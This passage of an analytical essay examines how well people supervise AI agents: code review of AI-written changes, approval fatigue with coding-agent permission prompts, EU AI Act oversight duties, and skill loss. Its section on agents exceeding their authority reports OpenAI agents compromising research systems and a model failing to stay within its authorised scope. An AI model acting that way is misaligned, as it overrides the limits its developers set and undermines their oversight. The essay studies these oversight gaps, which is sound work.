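| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers commented on more changes, even though the percentage they commented on fell. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end. If the percentages apply to those totals, people commented on 39 changes at the start and about 65 at the end, while the number that no person looked at rose from 11 to about 99.

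It isn't clear that this did any harm. The company later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps some of the human review had never been necessary. But a company reverses a change only after somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI tools.

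The reviewers had too many AI-written changes to check; they were not simply careless. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a human review, and set targets for reviewing as well as for output.

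The imbalance is greater at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. A researcher who did nothing except watch agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Yet over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have been trivial, and OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks would have failed without them.

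### Approving one step after another

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show negligence. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester received a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

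Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm. Someone protecting her own files would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful too. Even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

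Users respond differently to plans that an agent presents before starting, and reject 39% of them. A user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it suggests that people engage more when questions are rare and concern what they want. The operator of the rescue aircraft supervised this way, inspecting one plan before any aircraft took off. The traveller would do better to see the train and the price once, just before payment, than to approve every click.

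Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a February 2026 Anthropic study. New users let the agent run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

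The experienced users may have found a better way to supervise. A care-home manager who stops watching the robot lift each resident, but comes when she hears one cry out, is still supervising it. But this method depends on a sign that something is wrong, and Mittal and colleagues' participants expected the worst failures to give few signs. The experienced users are also the people who kept using the product, and those who trusted it least may have given up early.

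### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, and professional supervision did not always prevent it. OpenAI says it discovered in July that agents had compromised its research systems. It temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

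Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By holding Astra back instead of releasing it with a warning that users should watch it closely, OpenAI treated the model's conduct as a fault to correct before anyone delegated to it.

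That seems right, because a developer can run the same test thousands of times and look for a pattern, while a user sees only her own few tasks. Porter would call the people who make this decision high-level principals, and they are the only delegators who can find a failure that occurs once in 500 runs. Users can still be responsible for the tasks they choose and the permissions they grant. But if OpenAI's specialists found out only afterwards what their agents had done, it would be unreasonable to expect the traveller to catch similar behaviour as it happens.

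### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer has to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
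- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

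The Act would help Loi and Spielkamp's personnel employee. Software that rates job applicants is on the list, so her employer would have to train her and let her overrule it. The Act is less specific about how much time she must have, and if she has two minutes for each applicant, her authority to overrule the software will hardly ever matter. The lifting robot may fall under the later date, depending on how the law classifies it as a product. Buying train tickets is not on the list, so the traveller has to rely on ordinary consumer law.

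The word "effectively" in Article 14 could be a hard standard to meet. If people catch about one dangerous command in seven, a provider can't plausibly claim that an "approve" button makes oversight effective. Telling overseers about automation bias may not help much either, since a person can know that she tends to click without reading and still do it.

### Someone to take the blame

Critics object that oversight duties put a person in place to take the blame when something goes wrong, because the company can say that a human approved every decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Esade's *Who's really in charge?* (2026), a report on a panel discussion, describes supervisors who are formally in charge but only validate what a system has decided.

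At the rate found in the experiment with dangerous commands, overseers like Anthropic's testers would approve about 86 of every 100 such commands. The company's records would then show a person's approval beside each of those 86, though hardly anyone in that person's position would have done better.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it doesn't put the duty on the personnel employee. Providers have to make oversight possible, and employers have to choose and train the overseers, so an untrained overseer is evidence against her employer. Loi and Spielkamp likewise deny that blaming or punishing the employee would achieve accountability, since the people who gave her the software and the deadlines would still have explained nothing. If employers abolished the overseer's job, the applicant would lose the only person who could look at the application again before the rejection went out.

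The reply is right about the law, but an employer can still dismiss the overseer whatever the Act says. Evidence about how well anyone could do her job would protect her. Airports collect such evidence by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners watch. A company could similarly insert harmless errors into the decisions its overseers check. If the overseers missed most of the errors, the company would have to give them fewer decisions or better information, or else admit that nobody was overseeing the system. It would also be much harder to blame one overseer for an error that nine in ten of her colleagues had missed in a test.

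### Losing the skill to check

People mostly learn to judge a kind of work by doing it. A restaurant owner who has hired cooks herself can tell whether her chef's account of a bad interview makes sense. If delegators stop doing a task altogether, they may lose the ability to supervise it, which is why Mateescu includes practical capacities among the conditions.

The evidence that AI has this effect is still thin. Mateescu relies on Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on measures of critical thinking and left more of their thinking to machines. A survey can't show which came first, and people who dislike working things out may use AI more. Mateescu also acknowledges that Gerlich didn't study delegation to agents.

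He and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that it is mainly experienced developers who can evaluate and correct AI-written code, and that relying on AI for a long time can erode these skills. Those developers gained their experience by writing code. At the company they studied, about 90% of proposed changes carried an AI label by the end, so its new engineers will have to learn to judge code in some other way. The study did not measure whether they do.

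A delegator can lose some skills and still supervise. If the traveller forgets how to work out connections from a printed timetable, he can still see that his ticket is for the wrong Friday. He needs to know when his meeting starts and roughly what the journey should cost, and he can keep that knowledge without buying tickets himself.

The care home has more to lose. If care workers never help residents to stand, they will be out of practice when the robot breaks down or a resident refuses it. They will also find it harder to tell whether the robot is lifting someone badly, because they will have forgotten what a good lift looks like up close. The manager could have them do the lifts themselves one morning a week. She would lose some of the time the robot saves, and the workers would strain their backs a little more, but they would be able to take over when needed.
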